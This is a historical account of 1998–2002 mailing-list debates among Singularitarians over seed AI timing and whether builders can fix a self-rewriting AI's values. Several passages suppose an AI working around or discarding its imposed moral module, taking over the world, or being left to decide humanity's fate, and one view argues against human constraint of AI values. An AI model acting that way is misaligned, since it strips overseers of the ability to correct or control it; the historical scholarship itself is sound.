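# The early Singularitarian debates over how soon to build seed AI, 1999 to 2002

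## The Singularitarians, their mailing lists and the idea of seed AI

The Singularitarians were a small group of technology enthusiasts who, around the year 2000, worked to bring about the Singularity, their name for the creation of intelligence greater than human. Between 1999 and 2002 a few dozen of them argued with each other and with their critics over how soon anyone should attempt it. The favoured means was a "seed AI", a program that would start below human level and redesign itself upward. Some wanted to build one as fast as possible. Others wanted to wait, proceed in small steps, or stop such projects by law or force. Most of the argument took place on two mailing lists, the Extropians list and its offshoot SL4. The central figure in the debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who was nineteen in the spring of 1999.

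### The Singularity and the self-improving program

The core of the idea predates the group. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

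Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its name. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said it would be caused by using technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He expected the means to create them within thirty years. He stressed the limits of forecasting more than Good had. He argued that forecasters can extrapolate technology until greater minds arrive, but have little to go on after that, because those minds will think of things the forecasters cannot. The lists also took the word "Power", for a being far above human intelligence, from Vinge's fiction.

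This definition doesn't specify how fast the change would happen. List members called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A takeoff was "hard" if it took hours to months and "soft" if it took years or more. In a discussion on the Extropians list in September 1998, Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft one or no Singularity at all. Most of those who expected a hard takeoff had seed AI in mind.

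In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. Yudkowsky (1998) had described the mechanism more fully in *Singularity Analysis*, two years before the lists' main quarrels, using three quantities. Power is the program's computing hardware, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of that hardware, and intelligence includes skill at programming. A smarter program therefore rewrites its own code to be more efficient, which makes it smarter on the same machine, and it then rewrites the code again.

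Whether this self-improvement continues without limit depends on how much each round adds. Suppose every gain in intelligence leads to a further gain half as large. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never passes 2, and the program stalls. Yudkowsky called such a stall a bottleneck. If every gain leads to another at least as large, the total grows without limit, and he called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point. At higher levels of intelligence, the program becomes able to design better chips or help with manufacturing, so it can increase its computing power too.

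He guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, because a program can tune its existing routines long before it understands its own design well enough to invent new ones. His precedent was EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself. He thought an AI that got through this bottleneck would quickly surpass human level.

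The essay has no numbers for the curve on which all this depends, and Yudkowsky subtitled it "A Series of Educated Guesses". He was answering Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropian movement, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would become superhuman at once. Yudkowsky strengthened More's case by noting that humans all have about the same level of intelligence, which could mean that every kind of mind gets stuck there. But he replied that people do not rewire their own brains, so their similarity is little evidence about a mind that can. He still allowed that a seed AI might stay at human level for years, and put the upper limit at ten, without showing how he derived that figure.

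*Singularitarian FAQ*, a list of common questions edited by the SL4 member Gordon Worley, gave newcomers a simpler version of the loop. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first design took a year, the second would take six months and the third three, and the endless series would be over within two years. The arithmetic is correct, but the scenario requires each doubling to take the same amount of thought, however fast chips have already become, and factories to deliver each new chip instantly. Worley brought in nanotechnology to help with the speed.

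### Nanotechnology, grey goo and uploading

On these lists, "nanotechnology" meant the machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, which would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Because they could copy themselves, they could make almost anything cheaply, including weapons.

The best-known fear was grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines keep copying themselves and consume the living world as raw material. Worley extended the scenario to all the matter in the universe, then listed it among the "minor concerns" that any serious project would easily avoid. Those who wanted seed AI built quickly worried more about nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) ranked nanowar first among the accidents that could end a young intelligent species, and treated the arrival of nanotechnology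 as a deadline for AI.

Uploading means copying or moving a human mind into a computer, for instance by scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An uploaded person could think faster than a biological brain allows, and perhaps edit their own software. Uploading therefore offered a second way to reach greater-than-human intelligence, starting from a human being. People who distrusted AI could hope to become the superintelligence themselves instead of facing one that somebody else had built.

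### The mailing lists

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which More had founded with Tom Bell. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and their politics leaned strongly libertarian. Members regularly discussed Drexler's machines, frozen bodies and the ethics of a society without government. The list was open until November 2000, when More began screening newcomers to keep out troublemakers. Yudkowsky (2000), replying to More on the list, predicted that screening would kill the list, since it was mainly useful as a meeting point for futurists.

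By then he had tried a closed list of his own. Yudkowsky announced it in *LIST* (1999), a post to the Extropians list on 5 April. The launch date was 11 April, though the charter in the same post gives "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a slip, since 11 March 1999 was a Thursday. He wanted to answer complaints that the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Members had to bring time, brains, influence or money. Since brains were in oversupply, he said he would relax the standard of dedication for any millionaire with a passing interest.

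The charter's opening summary gave the members' purpose as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". It ruled out discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and referred such questions back to the Extropians. Under the detailed rules, which are in a second archived copy of Yudkowsky's post, a member could post an opinion, someone could respond, and the author could answer once. Any further argument had to move to the Extropians list or wait at least a week for a full counter-article. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list was therefore a poor place to ask whether Singularitarians should hurry, and that argument took place in front of people who had never agreed to the goal.

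There were other small, short-lived lists. A September 1998 post, *Singularity mailing list*, advertised one called transtopia, for discussing practical ways to prepare for and survive the Singularity. It was a companion to a more technical list on superintelligence.

SL4 lasted longer. It was named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale for grading how much technological change a person can take in without shock. Level four covers the Singularity and superintelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* explains that readers find their place by asking which level they can face with "calm acceptance"; lower levels then seem boring and higher ones flaky. The list was in use from 2000, and subscribers could skip the introductory arguments that newcomers kept reopening elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus"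 list rather than a "free speech" one, and moderated it accordingly. The first SL4 chat, in February 2002, ran on the Extropy Institute's server. According to a later page for the SL4 chat room, many of its regulars also frequented the Extropian room. The page gives meeting times in "Singularity Standard Time", the time in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived.

### The disputants

Few of the people in these disputes built AI for a living. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he helped found in 2000, and by June 2002 he was signing his posts as its Research Fellow. Emerson (2004), in the Institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, asked donors for money towards Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary". Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was the Institute's main early backer. Samantha Atkins, who shared his surname, was a software engineer.

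Ben Goertzel had the most practical experience of the problem. He was a mathematician who ran Intelligenesis, later Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking program and collapsed in 2001. The rules of the 1999 list give comments on Webmind as an example of a suitable post. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher who finished his doctorate in London in 2000 and then taught at Yale. Robin Hanson, an economist, held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley in 1998 and moved to George Mason University the next year. He kept asking believers in the Singularity what rate of change they meant and why they expected it. Hal Finney wrote encryption software for PGP, a program for private email. Eugen Leitl was a chemist by training. Den Otter, who argued for waiting until people could upload, used only that name on the lists, and den Otter's occupation is unclear.

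### From believers to activists

An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. In a passage on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later recalled that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. He then changed its meaning from anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He also assigned arbitrary percentages to levels of commitment, with 25 percent for helping when a chance turned up, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many members activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

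His *Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000, contain four principles that define a Singularitarian and five that describe what most Singularitarians think. The defining four are "Singularity", "Activism", "Ultratechnology" and "Globalism". "Singularity" concerns what a person believes the event to be and leaves wide room for disagreement. "Ultratechnology" holds that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with machines; members may have religious motives but must keep them out of the engineering. "Globalism" requires a willingness to share the fate of everyone else, which excludes anyone who hopes to be the first upload and leave humanity behind. A Singularitarian may seek godhood only if they believe it is open to all, and may expect the first builders of AI to control the universe only if they are content for another Singularitarian to build it.

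The descriptive principles are less demanding. "Apotheosis" is the hope of endless growth for every human being. "Intelligence" puts good thinking above any ideology, including Singularitarianism. "Independence" makes the Singularity a personal goal, which the last surviving member would go on pursuing alone, and denies authority to any leader, including Yudkowsky. Under "Solidarity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity as fast as possible. Nine months earlier, the restricted list's charter had called for haste in its first line, but the *Principles* presents it as a majority opinion that a member could reject and still be a Singularitarian.

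The principle of "Nonsuppression" was that members should not ban or sabotage technologies they feared. Yudkowsky applied it even to nanotechnology, which he opposed regulating although he expected it to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He saw the principle partly as a truce, because for everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, somebody else probably feels the reverse, and both lose if they spend their effort wrecking each other's work. He also thought that a ban would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists, that fear of one technology would spread to the rest, and that no human could be trusted to know which ones to stop. The truce did not protect a project that moved against a member's technology.

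In June 2002 the distinction between believing in the Singularity and acting to influence it led to a dispute over Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who was making the Singularity known to a wide public. Goertzel had defended Kurzweil on SL4 as someone who helped people understand the Singularity and surely wanted to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that whenever he had raised the idea of influencing it, Kurzweil had not understood him. Kurzweil argued from curves of computing power that the Singularity was bound to happen. Yudkowsky thought this gave him a motive to reject any proposal for improving the odds, because accepting one would mean admitting that the Singularity might otherwise fail or go wrong.

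Yudkowsky reported two remarks as evidence. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029, but said events would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040 at the earliest. And when Yudkowsky asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that they were another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to stay on course. If that was his considered view, he expected greater-than-human minds to leave the pace of progress unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with either Good or Vinge. But both remarks come from an opponent's account of live conversation, and the motive is Yudkowsky's inference. Yudkowsky granted that Kurzweil's publicity probably did more good than harm, but wanted him to urge students to enter relevant professions or pay for research on modelling the brain. Until then, he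 would call Kurzweil only "a man with an idea", whereas he saw the Singularitarians as people with a cause.

The disputes over timing made sense only among people who, like Yudkowsky, did not think a curve fixed the date. His own side was inconsistent about this. Worley defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to produce the Singularity, but the same document said that Singularitarians regard it as inevitable and therefore concentrate on making it safe. According to Worley, the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff fell between 2005 and 2010, the more cautious ones ran to 2030, and most members agreed that if nothing had happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. Kurzweil called himself a Singularitarian in a 2005 book, using the word in a looser sense, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "elder Singularitarians".

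### The surviving record

Readers today depend on copies of these arguments. The Extropians posts survive in a software-generated archive from November 2002. The SL4 archive has moved at least once. Arctic Fox (2001) directed readers to an archive at sysopmind.com, while the copy now online dates from July 2013. Messages from 2002 and 2004 in that copy carry intelligence.org addresses, which the Institute did not adopt until 2013, so somebody apparently replaced the old ones throughout. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the arguments themselves, but the links and signatures in that copy are poor evidence of what readers saw at the time.

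Dating the essays takes more care. Several survive as copies on other people's sites, in whichever version the copyist saved. The copy of *Principles* is dated 1 January 2000 but was revised on 19 April 2001, and its remarks on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be and remain benevolent, belong to the revision. The copy of his strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), was last changed on 25 April 2001. A sentence in either may have been written more than a year after the essay's original date.

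Later accounts also contain errors and omissions. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the start of SL4 to around 2001, a year too late. Worley's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written some two decades afterwards, describes a list on which Yudkowsky argued that AI was dangerous by default and gradually won Worley over. The FAQ that Worley edited at the time does treat an AI built that day as likely to go wrong, but the memoir leaves out the FAQ's position that this was no reason for delay and that the Singularity should come as soon as possible.

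None of these documents shows how many people held a given view, and the posts record only the views of subscribers who cared enough to write. Yudkowsky did plan a way to measure support. Under the rules of the restricted list, a member had to hold a vote and find at least 80 percent support before writing "Singularitarians believe". But posts there were semi-confidential unless their writers marked them public, so any such votes would have stayed among the members. In public, Yudkowsky presented his principles as majority opinions without giving a tally, and Worley told newcomers that they were "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be".

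## December 1998: can the builders choose a seed AI's values?

The debate over how soon to build seed AI grew out of an earlier one about its goals. In December 1998, members of the Extropians list argued over whether the builders of a seed AI can decide what it will want after it has rewritten itself many times. If they can, a slower and more careful project may produce a kinder mind; otherwise the extra care is wasted, and they might as well hurry. The argument began in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" and had spread to another, "Singularity: AI Morality", by 7 December.

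### The Prime Directive

Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea of giving an AI built-in laws like those that make the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories protect and obey people. On 7 September Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long design document that was then about half finished. One section was titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, quoted the rule Yudkowsky offered instead, "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI", and called it silly. He asked how any limited being could know in advance what another mind would find arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied on 12 September that he had never said the rule was easy or even achievable, only that builders should never break it on purpose. His new wording forbade coercions and lies, required builders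 to warn the AI that it was fallible, and otherwise let it "make up its own bloody mind".

A "coercion", in this sense, is any goal that the AI could not have reached by logic alone. When another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested a rule of long-term rational self-interest, Yudkowsky rejected it as a coercion, and he ruled out even a built-in rule to serve the truth. But he accepted that a mind designed to act only in pursuit of goals would do nothing without one. He wrote on 15 September that the AI therefore needs a starting goal, but it has to be one that the AI could have thought of by itself and remains free to reconsider. He called such working guesses "Interim" goals, which the AI would act on until it knew what was really worth pursuing.

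Yudkowsky expected imposed goals to fail because a seed AI keeps replacing its own architecture. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that an AI can rebuild a goal from the reasons for it, but an arbitrary goal has no reasons behind it, so if it drops out at any stage it is lost for good. He gave an 85 percent chance that there is a level of intelligence beyond which the logical goals are certain to win, at least in AIs that humans could design, but he did not derive the figure. The argument also leaves out a reason for an AI to protect an arbitrary goal. While the AI has the goal, it can foresee that a successor without that goal would do less to achieve it, so it has a reason to copy the goal into the successor.

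In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethical Powers wouldn't take humanity apart for spare atoms. He said his commitment to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of such outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent. By 7 December he was saying that he had been happy with the prediction of ethical Powers until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant.

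### The argument from unknown values

On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) argued with Paul Hughes, a list member who said he would choose survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky answered that the wish to survive was one of evolution's "genetic puppet strings". He said his own highest goal, the Singularity, came from a chain of pure logic, and he challenged anyone to produce a shorter one. Alejandro Dubrovsky asked to see the chain, and Yudkowsky (1998) set it out the next day.

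He listed a single "Rational Assumption", RA1: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He also listed a "Logical Assumption", LA1, that moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and do not depend on anyone's opinion. He supported LA1 with a kind of wager. If it is false, nobody can truly say that he is wrong to do as he likes, and he likes to behave as if it were true.

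The chain starts from a mind with no goals. Either at least one goal has some value, or none does. If p is the probability that at least one does, and V(A) is what option A is worth in that case, then the expected value of A is p × V(A), because every option is worth zero if nothing has value. As long as p is above zero, however small, option A beats option B whenever V(A) is greater than V(B). A rational mind can therefore act as if something matters. Yudkowsky stated explicitly that this does not prove that anything does.

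So far the mind's goal has no content. Yudkowsky connected it to the Singularity with two claims, which Dubrovsky (1998) quoted in his reply: superintelligence is the best way to find out the unknown values, and a superintelligence will try to find the correct values and act on them. Yudkowsky called both claims very probable but too complex to justify in the post. If they hold, creating a superintelligence is worthwhile whatever the ultimate goal turns out to be.

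The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that either there is a real morality common to everyone or nothing has any value. Dubrovsky pointed out a third possibility, that the right answers might differ between observers and still bind each of them, so a person could be wrong even if LA1 were false. Yudkowsky accepted this on 4 December and said he should perhaps have written "opinion-independent", but he knew of no equally plausible case of this kind that weighed strongly against the Singularity. The wager in favour of LA1 has another weakness, because if there are no true answers, Hughes is as free to put survival first as Yudkowsky is to pursue the Singularity.

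Hal Finney asked how anyone could single out one "absolute" morality from the endless number of possible rules for ranking actions. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know whether one existed. He compared it to objective reality, which people also believe in even though they cannot say why one description of the world is the true one. He said it would take a superintelligence to settle the question.

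Even if it could, the argument still depends on the superintelligence acting on what it finds, and on 6 December Dan Fabulich asked why it should. In Fabulich's view, a superintelligence would have to judge any new moral rule by the standards it already had, including its standards for changing standards. Greater intelligence might only make it better at pursuing its existing interests. The p × V(A) step cannot answer this, because it shows only that a mind in doubt may act as if something matters, not what a mind that already wants something else will do.

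### Bostrom's reply

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued against RA1. He wrote on 4 December that nobody knows the moral facts in detail, but that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He added that if people know some simple moral truths, one of them may be that those now alive should get the chance to live through the Singularity. He then argued that if postponing the Singularity by one year greatly raised everyone's chance of survival, it would be right to wait.

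Yudkowsky replied the same day. He would say only that there was at least a 90 percent chance that such torture was not right, though he added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He conceded that his argument would fail if RA1 failed, for instance if a radio message from space explained the meaning of life. But he saw no need for builders to act on moral guesses. He argued that if saving the living was the right thing to do, the superintelligences would see that and do it. If they were not bound by morality, there was a "REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out whether they were except by trying.

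Bostrom answered that knowledge does not require complete certainty, and that his argument worked equally well with probabilities. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) mistakenly took this to mean that they basically agreed. Someone who is unsure of every moral claim, but believes that human survival is probably good, still has enough reason to consider a year's delay. Bostrom also did not need LA1. He told Dubrovsky on 11 December that he was not claiming that ethics contains objective truths, only that if it does, the wrongness of torture for fun is fairly safely one of them.

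In a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, Bostrom also objected that he was not at all certain a superintelligence would be moral, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but would not necessarily be motivated to do good. He therefore argued that builders should give it strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that values human survival.

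Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that builders should program the AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI that took a rigid definition literally and kept people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. He thought a small error in the starting values would either cancel out as the AI improved or grow with each round, and nobody could predict how an error that grew would end. He gave coercions a 1 percent chance of reaching "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. Binding enhanced humans with lasting coercions as well would cut that to one in ten thousand. Again he did not say where the numbers came from.

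Bostrom (1998) replied the next day, proposing that the builders define a moral system that places great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They would not need to spell out every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they had meant the system to apply. This partly answers the objection about definitions, provided the AI wants to follow the intended meaning rather than the literal wording. As a safeguard, Bostrom also suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He said that if the builders got it wrong, humanity was possibly finished.

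Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about what the builders owed to humanity. Yudkowsky thought it immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans, because this would impose an unproven value on them. In a message that Hughes quoted, he said he had never proposed to exterminate anyone, but would leave the decision to superintelligence even if he knew that the result would be human death. Bostrom would not vote for a policy of martyrdom. He argued that even if favouring humans were slightly immoral, people want to survive, and the universe has enough resources to support them. He added that human life might turn out to matter a great deal, so it made sense to protect it when doing so would sacrifice little. That argument should have mattered to Yudkowsky, who claimed not to know what is valuable.

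### Brown's question and Hanson's experiment

Billy Brown, who wrote as a programmer, agreed with Yudkowsky about the engineering but drew the opposite conclusion. Brown (1998) wrote on 7 December that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system as complex as a seed AI. He questioned why anyone should build one and proposed a powerful tool instead. The tool would have one goal and stop when it had achieved it. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought, and it could write other programs but not recode itself while running. People could use it to enhance human intelligence before anyone's AI took over the world.

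Yudkowsky answered within hours that the reason was "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists", since he expected grey goo within a few years of 2000 if nuclear war did not come first. Somebody would eventually build a seed AI anyway, he said, so the important questions were when and who. He also doubted that Brown's tool would work, and saw a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability. A program needs subgoals to break up a hard problem, he argued, and once it reasons about them, its real goals may differ from those the programmers wrote down. If two modules can analyse each other, the program is already examining itself. He added that the self-revising program EURISKO would have collapsed if it could not watch which of its rules worked.

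Brown answered on 8 December by proposing that builders start with a code-writing tool, which they could sell to pay for research, and spend several years extending it. After that, humans would choose each improvement, have the AI write it and install the result themselves. Brown accepted that this arrangement could not last, because someone would eventually make a sentient version by accident, but he expected the AI to help everyone who had a copy for perhaps a decade before then. He hoped that by that time people could connect parts of the AI to their own brains, so that humanity's fate would not depend on one individual.

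Meanwhile Bostrom had told another sceptic, John Clark, that the key was to choose a superintelligence's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone. He wrote that he was not proposing coercion, because such a superintelligence would not need it, just as people who have no wish to commit crimes need no police.

Brown replied on 9 December that listeners should trust the programmers on this. He argued that people cannot write even a simple fixed program without bugs, and a seed AI would have at least several hundred thousand lines of code that changed as it ran. A fixed morality module would sooner or later break, or the AI would find a way round it, while a module that changed with the rest of the code would mutate unpredictably. Brown concluded that the best anyone could do was to teach the AI to deduce its own rules and hope that they required it to be nice. He added that a clever AI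 would recognise an imposed morality as mind control and might react badly.

The bugs are good evidence that nobody could predict such a program in detail. They are weaker evidence for Brown's claim that lasting values are impossible even in theory, because a program can keep one property while much else in it changes. His argument also counts against his own remedy, a method for deducing moral rules. That method is part of the program too, and if everything else mutates, it is hard to see why the method would not. Yudkowsky's search for correct answers faces the same difficulty, unless reasoning repairs itself in a way that values do not. The complaint about mind control depends on the AI having wishes of its own that the imposed ones frustrate. Yudkowsky had himself told the list in September that rebelliousness comes from evolution and does not appear in a machine unless somebody puts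 it there.

Robin Hanson thought that builders could do a little more than teach an AI and hope it behaved well. They could create many AIs, watch how they treated each other in closed environments, repeatedly select those that behaved morally, and release them once the behaviour seemed stable. But Hanson expected evolutionary pressure to act on them again after release. The only real ground for confidence, he thought, was that good behaviour would benefit an AI in a world where most other creatures also behaved well. This makes the solution depend partly on the AI's surroundings rather than its design, and it assumes many AIs of comparable strength.

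Yudkowsky objected that any AI which people can safely contain is not the kind they need to worry about. Hanson replied on 10 December that superpowers will develop from smaller powers, so people might make the smaller ones moral while they still can and hope that their descendants inherit some of that morality. This modest claim exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's argument, since a seed AI by definition begins below human level and has to pass through a stage at which its builders can still examine and change it.

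### What follows for timing

A simple model shows why the answer mattered to the later argument about how soon to build seed AI. Let d be the chance that civilisation survives until someone finishes the AI, and s the chance that the finished AI turns out well. The chance of a good outcome is d × s. Each year of delay lowers d, because a war or an accident may come first. If the builders cannot influence the AI's values, working on those values does not raise s, so delay only lowers the product and the best date is the earliest possible.

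Suppose that s is fixed at 30 percent and that the world has a 2 percent risk of destruction each year. Launching today gives a 30 percent chance of a good outcome, and launching in ten years gives about 25 percent. But if ten years of work on values could raise s to 50 percent, waiting would give about 41 percent. Waiting gives the better chance if the work raises s above about 37 percent.

Bostrom denied the premise that s is fixed. He thought builders could choose lasting values and that intelligence alone would not supply good ones, so care would do much good and carelessness much harm. He allowed that "sooner" might be a good rule of thumb, depending on the state of nanotechnology, but wanted as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky did not dispute the form of the calculation. He told Bostrom that he did not morally care when in the next thousand years or so the Singularity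 came, and that probability mattered far more than time. He was in a hurry because he thought delay gave humanity more chances to wipe itself out. On 6 December he went further and said that circumstances could change how much harm delay did but could never make delay beneficial.

That last step does not follow even from his own view. He thought a seed AI could go insane if its builders gave it sloppy or contradictory goals, and under the Prime Directive they were to check all its goal reasoning three times. Time spent on that work would raise s without anyone choosing the AI's values. Someone who thinks, as Brown did, that values cannot be set and that an AI left to itself may well be hostile has a reason to build something else. Yudkowsky's argument for haste therefore also depended on the nanotechnology deadline and on the belief that an unconstrained mind would do right, where "right"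 might not include human survival.

### Default goals and the orthogonality thesis

The dispute resumed in February 1999. Yudkowsky now said that a formal goal system of a certain kind would generate its own goals whatever goals it started with, and Bostrom replied "What?!?". Bostrom then offered a compromise in which builders could give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and let them revise it once they were intelligent enough to do so safely. He argued that if an objective morality existed, they would discover it and change their values accordingly, so the default would do no harm, and if none existed, people would be glad of the default. Yudkowsky said on 24 February that he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but much happier if the builders got the goals they wanted by adjusting the AI's knowledge and explaining the reasons to it. He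 still feared that goals imposed at startup would drive it insane. The remaining disagreement was about how to set values, and the next day Bostrom told Brown that they had narrowed the matter down to "an implementation issue".

In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) tried to show why the implementation mattered. He imagined two AIs that begin by making the same choices. Bostrom's has an unexplained initial goal of maximising joy, while Yudkowsky's has reached its goals by provisional reasoning. Each then finds that storing goals as separate items is inefficient, and redesigns itself to stop doing so. Yudkowsky's AI can translate its reasons into the new design, but Bostrom's may treat its initial goal as a leftover of the old design and discard it. The comparison favours Yudkowsky's AI because he had removed the checking of justifications from Bostrom's, or at least exempted the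 initial goals from it. It also gives a reason for patience that he did not intend. He had realised only that day that his design needed no goal system, and wrote that a week earlier the redesign would have taken him completely by surprise. He conceded that his own AI would shut down if it had not thought the change through.

Yudkowsky was also changing the theory behind the design. On 24 March 1999 he told the list that he had separated Interim goals from the idea of objective morality, and that the old section on them was out of date. The Prime Directive was now for builders to spread goals through the AI's whole body of knowledge, so that the goals would reassemble themselves if the architecture changed. In September 2000 he told Samantha Atkins that, unlike two years before, he now believed builders could give an AI default goals to follow in case life had no meaning. This was close to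 the compromise that Bostrom had offered in February 1999.

Bostrom's side of the argument later became a standard idea called the orthogonality thesis, which he introduced in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In 1998 he claimed only that he was not certain a superintelligence would be moral, but he already distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it. In March 1999 he added that people revise their lesser values in light of more fundamental ones, and so never change the fundamental ones by deliberate, rational choice. Yudkowsky objected that people do so whenever they change religion.

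The thesis contradicts a claim that Yudkowsky's argument needed, that a superintelligence will try to act on the correct values. Yudkowsky later came to believe that AIs are "not automatically nice", and included this in a list of statements that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one. But the thesis does not answer Brown's objection, because it implies only that a mind with humane values is possible, not that programmers know how to build one or how to keep those values in place while the program rewrites itself.

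## The argument for haste: seed AI before nanotechnology, 1999 to 2000

A month after the dispute over values, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list why he thought building seed AI was urgent. Another member, Bryan Moss, had invited guesses about the next major technologies, mostly for fun. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 5 January, in *Major Technologies*, that he expected a "major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI, that is, finished a superintelligence before more destructive inventions came into use. He thought the outcome would be settled by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

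He expected the strain on society to begin with collaborative filtering, software that recommends things to people based on what similar people liked. Neurohacking, altering brains to improve their abilities, would follow and provoke religious riots and government bans. He thought nanotechnology could arrive at any time and that its first uses would be entirely destructive. Researchers at Zyvex, a Texas company founded to build Drexler's machines, or at the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit Drexler had co-founded to promote them, would naively publish what they knew. Someone would then reduce the Earth to grey goo.

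Yudkowsky argued that seed AI had to be built before nanotechnology, on ordinary computers, even though nanotechnology would make very fast ones. He thought the seed AIs that already existed when nanotechnology arrived would be too crude to use the new hardware, and those designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, during which somebody would destroy the planet. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted Zyvex's researchers to work in groups of three and take truth tests, and ideally to keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

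### Why nanoweapons would be less stable than nuclear ones

Billy Brown, who a month earlier had proposed building a tool instead of a seed AI, objected within an hour and a half. He assured Yudkowsky that the people at Foresight took grey goo seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it. He also denied that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He wrote that the death toll would be huge and that the weapons of the time could set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but that the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Despite these objections, he asked in the same message where to sign up for the project.

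Yudkowsky conceded that defensive nanomachines, which the lists called active shields, might cope with malfunctioning assemblers (Drexler's self-copying machines). He did not think shields could ever stop "military red goo", his name for self-copying machines designed as weapons. He argued that nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, give less warning while a country developed them, give a greater advantage to whoever struck first, and offer more to gain from their use. Mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation, would stop working. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to acquire nanotechnology might launch its missiles while they were still useful.

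He knew of only one "halfway sane" analysis, *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that if machines copy themselves and double in number every fifteen minutes, a country that starts arming one hour before its rival soon has sixteen times as many. The lead disappears within hours or days, when both sides run out of raw material and energy. Each side therefore has a strong reason to start first, and whichever is ahead has a reason to attack before it loses the advantage. By contrast, a nuclear power gains little from building faster than its rival, because the rival needs only enough surviving bombs to retaliate.

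Gubrud argued that nanotechnology would also weaken the nuclear stalemate. Deterrence depends on weapons that an enemy cannot find or destroy. Swarms of tiny sensors could find submarines, and insect-sized saboteurs could disable missiles on the ground. Assemblers could build machines to dig shelters for whole populations. A government with these technologies might believe it could win a nuclear war.

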